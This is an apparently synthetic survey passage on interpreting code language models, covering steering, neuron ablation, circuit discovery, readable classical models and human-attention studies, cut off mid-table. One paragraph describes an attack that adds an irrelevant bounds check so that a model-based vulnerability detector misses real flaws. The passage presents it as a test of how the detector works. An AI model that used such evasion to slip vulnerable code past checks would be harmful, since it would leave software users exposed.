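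In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kriz Tahimic and Charibeth Cheng used published autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b, a general-purpose model from Google. They gave the model short Python problems from MBPP and recorded its hidden states just before it began each answer. They chose a feature for steering by comparing how often each feature was active before correct and incorrect programs. The best feature was active 22 percentage points more often before correct programs.

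Adding this feature's direction could turn a wrong program into a right one. Asked to count the characters in a string, the model first wrote:

```python
def char_frequency(string):
    return dict.fromkeys(string, 0)
```

This sets every count to zero. After steering, the model wrote a loop over the string that added one to a character's count each time that character appeared.

Steering fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. These percentages fit a test set of 272 incorrect and 116 correct programs, in which case steering fixed 11 and broke 17. The researchers chose the steering strength to fix as many programs as possible, without counting the ones it broke.

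Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when another feature predicts an error. That feature found 98.5% of the incorrect programs, and 70.3% of its warnings were right, for an F1 of 0.821. These rates imply that it flagged about 381 of the same 388 programs. Flagging all 388 would give a slightly higher F1 of 0.824. Steering only the flagged programs would leave only about three of the 116 correct ones unsteered.

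They also altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the steering direction. This broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature that didn't distinguish correct from incorrect code. The direction clearly matters, but it may not represent correctness. The altered model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, and the direction mainly raised the scores of spaces, tabs and comment markers. A direction that helps the model start writing code would have the same effect.

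### Neurons for one programming language

Ablation can also test whether a model has separate components for separate languages. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, began with the logit lens, which takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and converts it into word scores as if it came from the last one:

scores = LayerNorm(h) · W

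W is the matrix the model normally uses for its final prediction, and LayerNorm rescales h first. When CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, the correct next token was `..`, which defines a range. The intermediate layers produced words such as `range`, `until` and `interval`, which are not keywords in either language. Across 42 translation directions, English words and keywords from several programming languages typically became likely about halfway through the network, before the correct token overtook them. The lens only reads hidden states, so it doesn't establish that the model needs these intermediate words.

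The researchers then looked for neurons that were active mostly on one language, using a measure based on entropy. A neuron active only on Go has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on English and all 11 programming languages in the study has an entropy of log 12, or about 2.5. They switched off the low-entropy neurons for each language and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found neurons that affected one language more than the others for most languages, but not clearly for C# or Java. In CodeLlama, only English had a clearly separate set of neurons.

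Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found that the entropy method picked the wrong neurons. When they switched off its "Java" neurons in the same Llama model, the Java score rose from 49.4% to 51.5%. Their own score multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss:

score(n, L) = average over programs in L of |aₙ| · |∂loss/∂aₙ|

The gradient matters because a neuron can be active on every Java program without affecting the next token. The researchers kept neurons whose score for one language was at least 1.5 times their score for any other. They compared each ablation with switching off the same number of random neurons. The table shows how many HumanEval-X problems Llama solved in up to three attempts.

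| Language | Neurons | Before | Its own neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6% | 6.7% | 31.1% |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4% | 27.4% | 51.2% |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3% | 7.9% | 37.8% |
| Go | 315 | 34.8% | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9% | 23.2% | 40.2% |

Java has neurons that matter more to it than to the other languages tested. C# was not tested, so the question remains open for C#. The Go result is especially convincing because the 315 neurons make up about 0.02% of the total, and switching them off barely changed the Python score.

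Llama's "Python" neurons are not specific to Python. Switching them off also cut the model's JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, while switching off random neurons cut it only to 37.2%. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the equivalent neurons hardly affected JavaScript. Switching them off lowered the Python score by 33 points, but switching off 9,400 random neurons lowered it by 22, so two thirds of the drop is not evidence of specialisation.

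### A circuit for vulnerability detection

A circuit is a set of components and connections that is sufficient to produce a behaviour, as *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines it. A very simple one for `set_name` might look like this:

```text
strcpy             -> "unsafe copy"  -> raises "vulnerable"
strlen(src) >= cap -> "length check" -> lowers "vulnerable"
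```

If the second path were missing, that would explain the wrong warning. Testing every connection by patching takes thousands of runs. Attribution patching approximates them all with gradients:

effect of a patch ≈ (activation in the other run − activation now) × ∂m/∂activation

According to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), this needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes more recent methods, which build a graph for a single prompt from transcoder features. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce a component's output from its input.

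Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, used one such tool, Circuit Tracer, on Gemma-2-2b without fine-tuning. They gave the model 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions from the PrimeVul dataset. In layer 7, they found the 20 neurons whose average activation was highest on vulnerable functions relative to safe ones. They ablated these neurons, and several other parts of the model, on functions the model had classified correctly.

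| Ablated | Vulnerable functions still classified correctly | Safe functions still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |

They report no random ablations, so the table doesn't show how much switching off 20 random neurons would reduce performance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of half. When Yin and colleagues switched off 315 random neurons in Llama, every language's score changed by less than five points. But that was a different model and task, and a small change can flip a yes-or-no answer if the model gave both options nearly equal probability.

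Gemma's apparent tendency to answer "safe" makes the result harder to interpret. The accuracies imply that the ablation tests used about 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If these were all the functions Gemma classified correctly, then before ablation it had recognised only 35% of the vulnerable functions and answered "safe" for about four functions in five. Any disturbance that made it answer "safe" more often would lower its accuracy on vulnerable functions but not on safe ones, whatever the ablated neurons represent. Switching off 20 other neurons with similar activations in the same layer would help to test this explanation.

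The study covers one model and one dataset, and Al Atiiq and colleagues acknowledge that circuits may differ in other models and languages. Their claim that detection uses only 16.1% of the model's capacity is based on a single buffer overflow, for which 16.1% of the nodes they examined were active.

Their main conclusion is that the model detects vulnerabilities "by absence". Attention heads recognise safe patterns such as bounds checks, and the model classifies a function as vulnerable when it finds none. Their evidence is that the five most distinctive heads all had more concentrated attention on safe functions than on vulnerable ones.

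If these heads did recognise safety, switching one off should make the model call more safe functions vulnerable. The paper reports switching off only one head, which is one of the five, and this had the opposite effect. The model missed 38.5% of the vulnerable functions but still recognised 95.1% of the safe ones. The paper reports no such test for the two heads it considers central. It also says that the model defaults to "vulnerable" when safe patterns are missing, and that it defaults to neutral or "safe" when layer 11 is missing. These two descriptions are incompatible, and the ablations support only the second.

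Function length could explain the attention pattern even if the model doesn't recognize which functions are safe. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so they tend to be spread more thinly over a longer function. The vulnerable functions were probably much longer, since they produced up to about 220,000 active values in a layer, compared with 5,000 to 15,000 for safe functions. A hidden state in this model has only 2,304 numbers, so totals that high must be sums over many tokens.

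Al Atiiq and colleagues propose an attack that suggests a better test. The attacker adds an irrelevant bounds check to vulnerable code. If the model detects vulnerabilities by the absence of safety checks, adding the bounds check should remove the warning, while adding a harmless statement of the same length should not.

### Routes the model does not normally use

A controlled intervention can still give a false picture of how a model works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes a case where patching sends information through a normally inactive route. The two-number example from the start of this section can show how this happens if we add a third number, d, which is zero for every real function, and let the probability be 0.9a − 0.6d. The detector still ignores the length check,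 because c doesn't appear in the formula.

If we now patch from a guarded function (c = 1, d = 0) to an unguarded one (c = 0, d = 0), but only along the direction halfway between c and d, both c and d become 0.5 and the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The patch causes this drop by giving d a value it never otherwise has, which makes it falsely appear that the detector uses the check to lower its warning.

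Ablation can also understate a component's effect, because components that carry the same information can mask each other's effects, as duplicate training examples do. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask for more than a change in behaviour before calling something a mechanism, including tests of alternative pathways and controls for reconstruction errors. By that standard, the 20-neuron result is still weak evidence of a mechanism.

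### Features that depend on the autoencoder

The autoencoder's training affects which features a researcher can find. In the example above, the feature for length checks was inactive only because a more specialised feature was active in its place, which is called absorption. An autoencoder can also split one concept among several features. In both cases, the information can be present even when a feature is inactive.

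How many features an autoencoder recovers also depends on its settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test on artificial data with 128 known features. One type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. They also report that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights sometimes score about as well on interpretability measures as those trained on real models.

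Researchers can partly check a feature by training several autoencoders to see whether it appears in each, then testing its description on examples that nearly fit. How they edit the hidden state also matters. If an autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state (3, 4) as (2.9, 3.7), replacing the original with the reconstruction changes the model's computation even when nobody has edited a feature. Adding only the intended change to the original state avoids this error. Tahimic and Cheng steered this way, so reconstruction error doesn't affect their results, although the choice of feature still depends on the autoencoder.

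Steering doesn't require an autoencoder. In a test of controlling which language a model writes in, steering with the average difference between hidden states scored 84.5, while a version using autoencoder features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two used different layers, so the features may not be the reason for the gap. They also argue that a feature can be useful for control even if its description is wrong. That is a fair defence of steering as a tool if the evaluation counts side effects, such as the 17 programs that Tahimic and Cheng's method broke.

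### Several circuits for one task

Circuit discovery usually averages the importance of each connection over a dataset and returns one circuit. Researchers then check its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the margin between the right and wrong answers, and a score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a high score doesn't mean the model uses a single mechanism. They mixed additions such as "10 + 50 =" with questions about which object was in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for additions scored 0.92 on additions and −0.17 on boxes. The circuit for the mixture scored 0.92 on additions and 0.70 on boxes, so it looked like a good explanation of both. But most of its connections came from one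 or both of the circuits found for each task separately.

Even within one task, a circuit found for one variant may not work on another. The researchers varied the wording, complexity or subject of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each circuit work on the other variant. In another 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. For example, a circuit for finding the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that question but 0.27 on finding the eighth.

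None of the four tasks involves code. The results were good for at least one task, completing a repeated sequence, where every circuit worked on the other variants. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that similar circuits of this kind recur in models of different sizes, which suggests that some circuits are stable.

To address this, Rai and colleagues group examples by which connections matter for each, then look for a circuit in every group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, not as proven mechanisms. This method would suit the vulnerability study, which ranked attention heads by averaging over nine types of weakness, including missing null checks, buffer overflows and use of memory after its release. A model could easily detect these in different ways.

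## Readable classical models compared with deep networks

If the detector that flagged `set_name` were a decision tree with three conditions, a programmer could read the reason for the warning directly, without a probe, patch or circuit. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models wherever a wrong decision could do serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position and contrasts these decisions with low-stakes ones such as choosing online advertisements. By that standard, a readable model matters much more for approving security-critical code than for completing a line.

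### The argument for a simpler model

Rudin uses the word "explanation" for a second model that imitates the original, such as the weighted sum that LIME fits to a detector's outputs. If the second model always matched the original, nobody would need the original, so the explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it is wrong for a tenth of them, a user cannot tell which tenth.

An imitation can also reproduce a model's outputs but misrepresent how the model produced them. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because race is correlated with age and criminal history. Similarly, an imitation of a code detector might reproduce its warnings well using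 each function's project name, even though the detector never sees that name.

A poor explanation also leaves developers with two models to debug. When a simple model predicts as well as the network, they gain no accuracy by taking on these risks. Menzies takes a similar view of software engineering in *BEWARE*, the abstract of a talk. He expects generative AI to change the field dramatically. But for classification, regression and optimisation, he says his experiments strongly suggest that other methods can be just as effective, particularly when tuned, and that these methods can produce short symbolic models that people can review.

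The argument for simple models assumes that they are as accurate as networks and that people can see more of how they work. Either assumption can hold without the other. A random forest may match a network's accuracy but be too large to read, while a list of five rules may be clear but miss most vulnerabilities.

Rudin's criticism applies best to explanations that imitate a model. If replacing `strcpy` lowers a detector's output from 0.9 to 0.3, the drop measures the detector itself, although a programmer may still misinterpret it. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) makes the related objection that methods with access to a network's internals vary in faithfulness and that researchers can test for this. In one such test on image classifiers, plain gradients passed and a modified version called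 guided backpropagation failed. The paper adds that even an incomplete explanation can expose a defect.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

On structured data with meaningful features, Rudin sees little difference in accuracy between simple classifiers, such as logistic regression, and complex ones, in which she includes random forests. She limits this claim mainly to such data. The code metrics used in defect prediction fit this description, but a function's raw tokens do not.

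Her theoretical argument concerns the set of all models that are nearly as good as the best one, f*:

R = {f : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε}

A finite dataset often fits many different models about equally well, and these models form its Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. The labels from Steenhoek and colleagues' vulnerability-detection networks often changed with the random seed, which suggests that the data permit many detectors but doesn't show that any of them is simple.

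To find a simple model, a developer can minimise

share of training examples misclassified + λ × size of the model

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training examples. A list of five rules that misclassifies 20% scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. A list of 40 rules that misclassifies 12% scores 0.12 + 0.40 = 0.52, so the shorter list has the better score. The longer one would score better only if λ were below about 0.0023. The best list is hard to find because the number of possible lists is enormous. Ordinary tree-building algorithms add conditions one at a time and don't look for the best combination.

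An algorithm called CORELS solves this problem for rule lists. From data on defendants in one Florida county, it produced three rules that use only age, sex and the number of past offences. The rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The result is weak evidence about deep networks because experts designed COMPAS by hand.

Rudin's experience with New York's electrical grid is more relevant to software. Her team predicted failures from messy records, and on a fixed dataset the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A readable model can end up more accurate because people can see what to fix.

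### Random forests and networks on vulnerable code

*Shallow or Deep?* (Mazuera-Rozo, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, 2021) compared a random forest with two deep networks on C and C++ functions. The convolutional network (CNN) looks for patterns in short stretches of tokens, and the recurrent network (RNN) reads the tokens in order. The comparison also included AutoML, a Google service that designs a network automatically. The forest received only weighted token counts, so it had no direct information about token order.

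They prepared five versions of the code, all of which replaced names with general labels. In the simplest version, every identifier became the same token, so `strlen` and `strcpy` would look identical. Other versions distinguished functions from variables, numbered the identifiers or kept small integers. Replacing the names prevented the models from using project-specific names as shortcuts, but it also hid which library functions the code called.

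The functions came from three sources. The first was a suite of artificial test programs. The second was GitHub, where the researchers collected functions before and after commits whose messages named a known type of weakness. The third was an existing dataset of real functions labelled by static analysers, which check code against written rules without running it. The table gives the range of Matthews correlations over the five versions for the two sources of real code.

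| Task | Random forest | CNN | RNN | AutoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: vulnerable or not | 0.22–0.33 | 0.24–0.31 | 0.02–0.48 | 0.00–0.30 |
| GitHub: type of weakness | 0.41–0.47 | 0.22–0.32 | 0.27–0.36 | 0.04–0.07 |
| Analyser labels: vulnerable or not | 0.14–0.17 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.04–0.19 |

The forest was about as good as the CNN at finding vulnerable GitHub functions and better than every network at naming the type of weakness. The RNN had the highest single score for finding vulnerable functions, 0.48 on one version, but it scored below 0.05 on the other four. In its best run, it found 97% of the vulnerable functions but flagged about 57% of the safe ones. The version on which it scored 0.02 differed from its best version only in keeping small integers, so unstable training is a more likely cause of the gap than anything in the code.

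With the analyser labels, every model was about 96% accurate, but a program that always answered "safe" would do as well because only about 4% of the functions were labelled vulnerable. The forest found 3% to 4% of the vulnerable functions, and AutoML's best run found 10%. The models performed similarly mainly because they all missed most of the vulnerable functions. These results are also weak evidence of how well the models find real flaws, because the labels came from rule-based analysers, which would score perfectly by definition.

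On the artificial programs, the networks were perfect and the forest almost perfect. When Mazuera-Rozo and colleagues read the examples, they found that nearly every safe function contained the keyword `static`. Earlier studies had used this dataset to evaluate detectors. A decision tree would probably have tested for `static` first, so anyone who looked at the tree would have noticed the problem. A readable model can therefore be useful even to researchers who intend to use a network.

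The comparison has several limitations. Mazuera-Rozo and colleagues excluded the shortest quarter and the longest quarter of the functions, partly because networks need a lot of computation to process long ones. After they replaced the names, 26% to 28% of the GitHub functions in the first task were duplicates, so the same code could appear in both training and test sets. AutoML required removing these duplicates, which may have put it at a disadvantage. They claim only that researchers should always include a well-tuned forest as a baseline, not that forests are better than networks in general.

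CNNs and RNNs are also older than Transformers, but the word-count classifier in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* did about as well as leading detectors from a later period. *Direction for Detection* (Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 87 highly cited papers on vulnerability detection and found no significant upward trend in F1 on the three most popular datasets. Scores would probably have risen if newer networks had a large advantage on these datasets, but the scores are hard to compare because the papers prepared and split the data differently.

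The forest's success only partly supports Rudin's argument, because she considers forests too complex to read, and the study did not include a short tree or rule list. The networks do seem to have gained little from token order, since a model without that information did about as well.

### Tasks without a simple counterpart

Crook and colleagues define the trade-off as the claim that, for some tasks, making a model perform better necessarily makes it harder to explain. Rudin denies that this is generally true but accepts that there may be exceptions, so they disagree about how common such tasks are.

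Crook and colleagues consider language a likely exception. They think predicting the next word well depends on many subtle relations that nobody can state simply. Researchers spent decades designing features by hand and applying general algorithms to text before networks that learned their own features overtook these methods. So much unsuccessful effort is evidence that a simple model is impossible, though not proof, since researchers may have missed the right features.

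For code, the clearest case is open-ended generation, which Menzies also leaves out of his claim. An n-gram model can produce code one token at a time, but it predicts each token from only the few before it. If it predicts `strcpy` in `set_name` from the previous four tokens, `return`, `-`, `1` and `;`, it can't use the length check that comes before them or any English request at the top of the file.

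Giving the model a longer context doesn't solve the problem, because the training data then contains too few examples of each sequence to count. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶ possible four-token sequences. A corpus of a trillion tokens can contain at most one in 10,000 of them, and each further token of context multiplies the possibilities by 10,000. Real code uses only a tiny fraction of these sequences, but new programs still contain many that the model has never counted.

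Another classical option is to search for an existing function whose description resembles the request. The user can see where the answer came from. But if the request combines two things that no stored function does together, the search can only return a function that does one of them.

### Models that contain their own explanation

Where an n-gram model does work, it provides a training-data explanation that needs no estimation. Suppose that the context `items.` occurs 20 times in the training files and that `add` follows it in 12 of these cases. The model predicts

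P(add | `items.`) = 12/20 = 0.60

A programmer can list all 20 places. If one file contains five of the 12 cases and no other occurrence of the context, deleting it changes the probability to

(12 − 5) / (20 − 5) = 7/15 ≈ 0.47

The file therefore contributed about 0.13. This is the exact effect of retraining without it, and computing it took two subtractions instead of an influence function. The list also makes duplicates easy to spot, because the same code would appear several times.

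Practical n-gram models often combine several sets of counts. A cache, for instance, adds counts from the file that the programmer is editing:

P = λ · P(open file) + (1 − λ) · P(training files)

Suppose the context appears four times in the open file and `add` follows it once, while the training files give `add` a probability of 0.60. With λ = 0.5, the combined probability is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.425, of which 0.125 comes from the open file and 0.30 from the training files. The calculation therefore shows how much the input and the training data each contribute, whereas a neural network requires a separate method for each.

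A nearest-neighbour model is just as direct. To classify `set_name`, it finds the most similar functions in its training data, say five, and outputs the fraction labelled vulnerable. If four are labelled vulnerable, the output is 0.8. Deleting one of those four brings in the sixth-closest function, so the output falls to 0.6 if that function is labelled safe and stays at 0.8 if it is labelled vulnerable.

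*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a similar display for neural networks that shows the training examples whose hidden states are closest to those of the new input. Although the two displays can look identical, a nearest-neighbour model computes its answer from the examples shown, whereas the network may have reached its answer in a way that has little to do with them. WheaCha's lists of similar training programs have the same weakness.

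A nearest-neighbour model is only as easy to understand as its measure of similarity. If the model counts shared tokens, a programmer can check why two functions are close. If it uses the distance between CodeBERT's hidden states instead, the neighbours still determine the output, but the programmer can't see why the network represents them as similar.

### When a classical model is hard to read

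A readable detector for calls to `strcpy` might look like this:

```text
calls strcpy?
  no  -> safe
  yes -> length check before the call?
           yes -> safe
           no  -> vulnerable
```

The tree would classify `set_name` as safe, and anyone could see why. A random forest of 500 such trees, each 20 conditions deep, would make up to 10,000 comparisons for one function and then count the trees' votes. Each comparison is simple, but there are too many for anyone to follow.

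A linear model with a weight for each of 50,000 words is an intermediate case. `set_name` contains only about a dozen different words, so a programmer could check the sum for this function in a minute. Understanding the whole model would mean studying all 50,000 weights.

Lipton argues that claims about readability are vague unless they specify what people are supposed to understand. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

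- Simulatability: a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand how the training procedure behaves, for instance whether it always reaches the same solution.

Linear models clearly have a training algorithm that is well understood, which deep networks lack. But a linear model with 50,000 weights is too large for a person to work through, and heavily engineered features make its individual weights hard to interpret. Lipton therefore rejects the general claim that linear models are easier to interpret. He points out that a linear model often needs elaborate features to match a network's performance, whereas the network can work on inputs that people recognise.

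The small tree above has this problem. To test its second condition, someone has to write a program that recognises a length check, which is harder than it looks. The check may be in a macro or in the calling function, or it may take a different form, such as a comparison with a stored length. Much of the difficulty of finding the vulnerability has moved from the model to the code that computes its input.

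Even a weight on a plain word can mislead. Lipton's example is that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age. The same can happen with `strlen`, as these invented counts show:

| Function contains | Functions | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 800 | 40 |
| `strlen` only | 50 | 2 |
| `strcpy` only | 50 | 40 |
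| Both | 100 | 30 |

Overall, 21% of the functions with `strlen` are vulnerable, compared with 9% of those without it. A model whose only input is `strlen` will give it a positive weight. But among functions that call `strcpy`, 30% of those with `strlen` are vulnerable, compared with 80% of those without it. If `strcpy` is added as an input, the weight on `strlen` becomes negative. Both models are easy to read, but a programmer who read only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion about `strlen`.

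Readable models don't end disagreements about importance either. Suppose a defect predictor computes

score = −3 + 0.01 × (lines added) + 0.5 × (number of developers)

A commit with 200 added lines and three developers scores 0.5, or a probability of 0.62. The lines contribute 2.0 and the developers 1.5 when measured from zero, so the lines appear to matter more. But each contributes 1.0 when measured from a typical commit with 100 lines and one developer. The baseline matters here just as it does for integrated gradients, but a programmer who can see the formula can work out why two explanation tools disagree.

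Rudin and Lipton agree more than their titles suggest. Rudin says interpretability has no all-purpose definition, and she criticises tree-building algorithms that may use 200 conditions where five would do. Neither would call a forest of decision trees or a list of 50,000 weights transparent as a whole. Lipton worries more than Rudin about giving up predictive power just because people distrust new methods.

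### Networks trained to be readable

Developers can also keep the network but constrain it during training so that people can follow its calculations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with Transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

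They tested the models on 20 simple choices between two ways of continuing a program, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models of similar overall ability. Switching off a circuit's parts severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

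The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. An early layer turns the opening quotation mark into two signals. One indicates that a quotation mark is present, and the other indicates whether it is double (positive) or single (negative). A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

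Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, a nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens averages 0.20, so the model closes both. If the same list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one.

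Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. They also made the model close a flat list twice by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment. Making the list longer caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Predicting failures on new inputs is stronger evidence than a plausible description of the circuit.

The researchers chose the three circuits they studied in detail because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the string circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left other components out of their description. In Lipton's terms, a person can simulate the string circuit but not the complete model.

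One part of the model, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, remained dense. It adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current one, so it is in effect an n-gram model with a context of one token. The table is still readable despite its many entries because each has an obvious meaning, and it stores common pairs so that the sparse weights don't have to.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a fixed total number of parameters, making the weights sparser makes the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing readability. They think such models are unlikely ever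 to match the most capable models. With the same amount of computation, a sparse model is therefore less accurate than a dense one, so the premise of equal accuracy does not hold.

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls the need to train a new model a "terrible cost" accepted for the sake of clean circuits. Later experiments have also used small models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studies five-layer networks trained on simple stories and lists their limited capacity as a restriction on what features they can reveal.

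*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights rather than circuits, partly in a sparse model trained on code. It reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. That would bring these networks closer to decomposability, although the same weight can play different roles in different circuits.

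Researchers disagree about whether the circuits describe what the complete model does. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits may not match the model's true computations. As with patching, the search may find a route that the complete model doesn't normally use. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

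They also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that convert each model's hidden states into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark instead of a double one. A similar change to the signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. A bridged model is again a second model that imitates the first, so Rudin's objection applies, but researchers can at least test the imitation by making a change in one model and checking its effect in the other.

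## Whether explanations match and help programmers

A programmer can understand an explanation without making better decisions with it. Studies with programmers therefore need to test separately whether models rely on the same words and code as people, whether people like an explanation, and whether it improves their decisions. An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others.

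### Where people and models look

For *Thinking Like a Developer?* (2021), Matteo Paltenghi and Michael Pradel recorded which parts of a Java method people looked at while working out its name. A web page showed the code blurred, and moving the mouse over it briefly made the tokens readable. They collected 1,508 records from 91 participants, using 250 methods from ten projects. They ranked the tokens once by how much attention people gave them and once by how much models did, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

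They compared people with a convolutional network and a Transformer. Besides regular attention, both have copy attention, which selects tokens to copy into the predicted name. Pradel and Paltenghi (2023), in a talk also called *Thinking Like a Developer?*, gave the correlations for all methods and for those that the model named fairly accurately (an F1 of at least 0.5):

| Model and type of attention | All methods | Accurately named methods |
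|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, regular | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Convolutional network, copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, regular | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Copy attention probably agrees better because it resembles what the participants were doing. The study's `updateState` method uses the variable `state` throughout, so people notice the word and a model can copy it. The Transformer's regular attention went largely to syntax. Pradel and Paltenghi call this attention wasted, but a model has to work out the program's structure from brackets and semicolons, whereas a person can see much of it from the layout. People also paid attention to text strings, which the models mostly ignored.

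Pradel and Paltenghi conclude that developers should build models that mimic people, since agreement between models and people was higher for methods whose names the models predicted accurately. However, easy methods could produce the same pattern. When the words of a method's name appear in its body, people look at those words and the model is likely to predict the name correctly, even if imitating people would not help it with harder methods.

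*Where to Look When Repairing Code?* (2023) compared developers' attention to code with that of two bug-repair models. The correlation with developers was 0.35 for SequenceR and 0.44 for Recoder, while developers' correlation with one another was 0.56. A correlation of 0.56 is a better standard for the models than 1, because even developers doing the same task look at different code.

Recoder agreed with developers more than SequenceR did, but its patches were no more likely to be plausible. According to Pradel and Paltenghi's talk, 27 participants made 98 attempts to fix 16 bugs and succeeded in 68. For each model, two of the 80 patches ranked in the top five for a bug were plausible. Among the top 100 for each bug, 17 of SequenceR's 1,395 patches were plausible, as were 10 of Recoder's 908. Several plausible patches may be for the same bug, so these counts don't show how many of the 16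 bugs each model could fix.

*Follow-Up Attention* (2024) found that larger language models did not agree much better with developers. The highest correlation was 0.23, for CodeGen, the largest model in the study. Attention was also only slightly useful for predicting which line a developer would look at next, with 47% accuracy against a baseline of 42.3%.

Researchers can increase agreement by training for it. *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026) fine-tuned a Transformer on eye-tracking data. The model then predicted a group's attention about as well as one participant's attention did. Unlike people, neural models tend to give high attention to the names of called methods, and the fine-tuned model was closer to people. But its predictions describe where programmers look, so they would not explain why a separate detector flagged `set_name`.

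### Which words matter when a model writes code

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, studied code generation from English descriptions. Two programmers marked the important words in 1,138 Python tasks from HumanEval and MBPP. On average, they marked seven of about 30 words per task, such as "sort", "largest" or a condition after "if". After a practice round, they agreed fairly well before settling their differences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 to 0.73.

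Kou and colleagues compared these words with the ones most important to six models. They measured importance in 12 ways, using attention weights, gradients or changes to the description. In one method, BERT masking, the language model BERT replaces a word in the description, the code model writes the program again, and the word's score depends on how much the program changes. The table shows agreement on the ten highest-scoring tokens, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

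| Model | Tasks solved | Agreement, BERT masking | Agreement, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot-1.5B | 3.6% | 0.28 | 0.17 |
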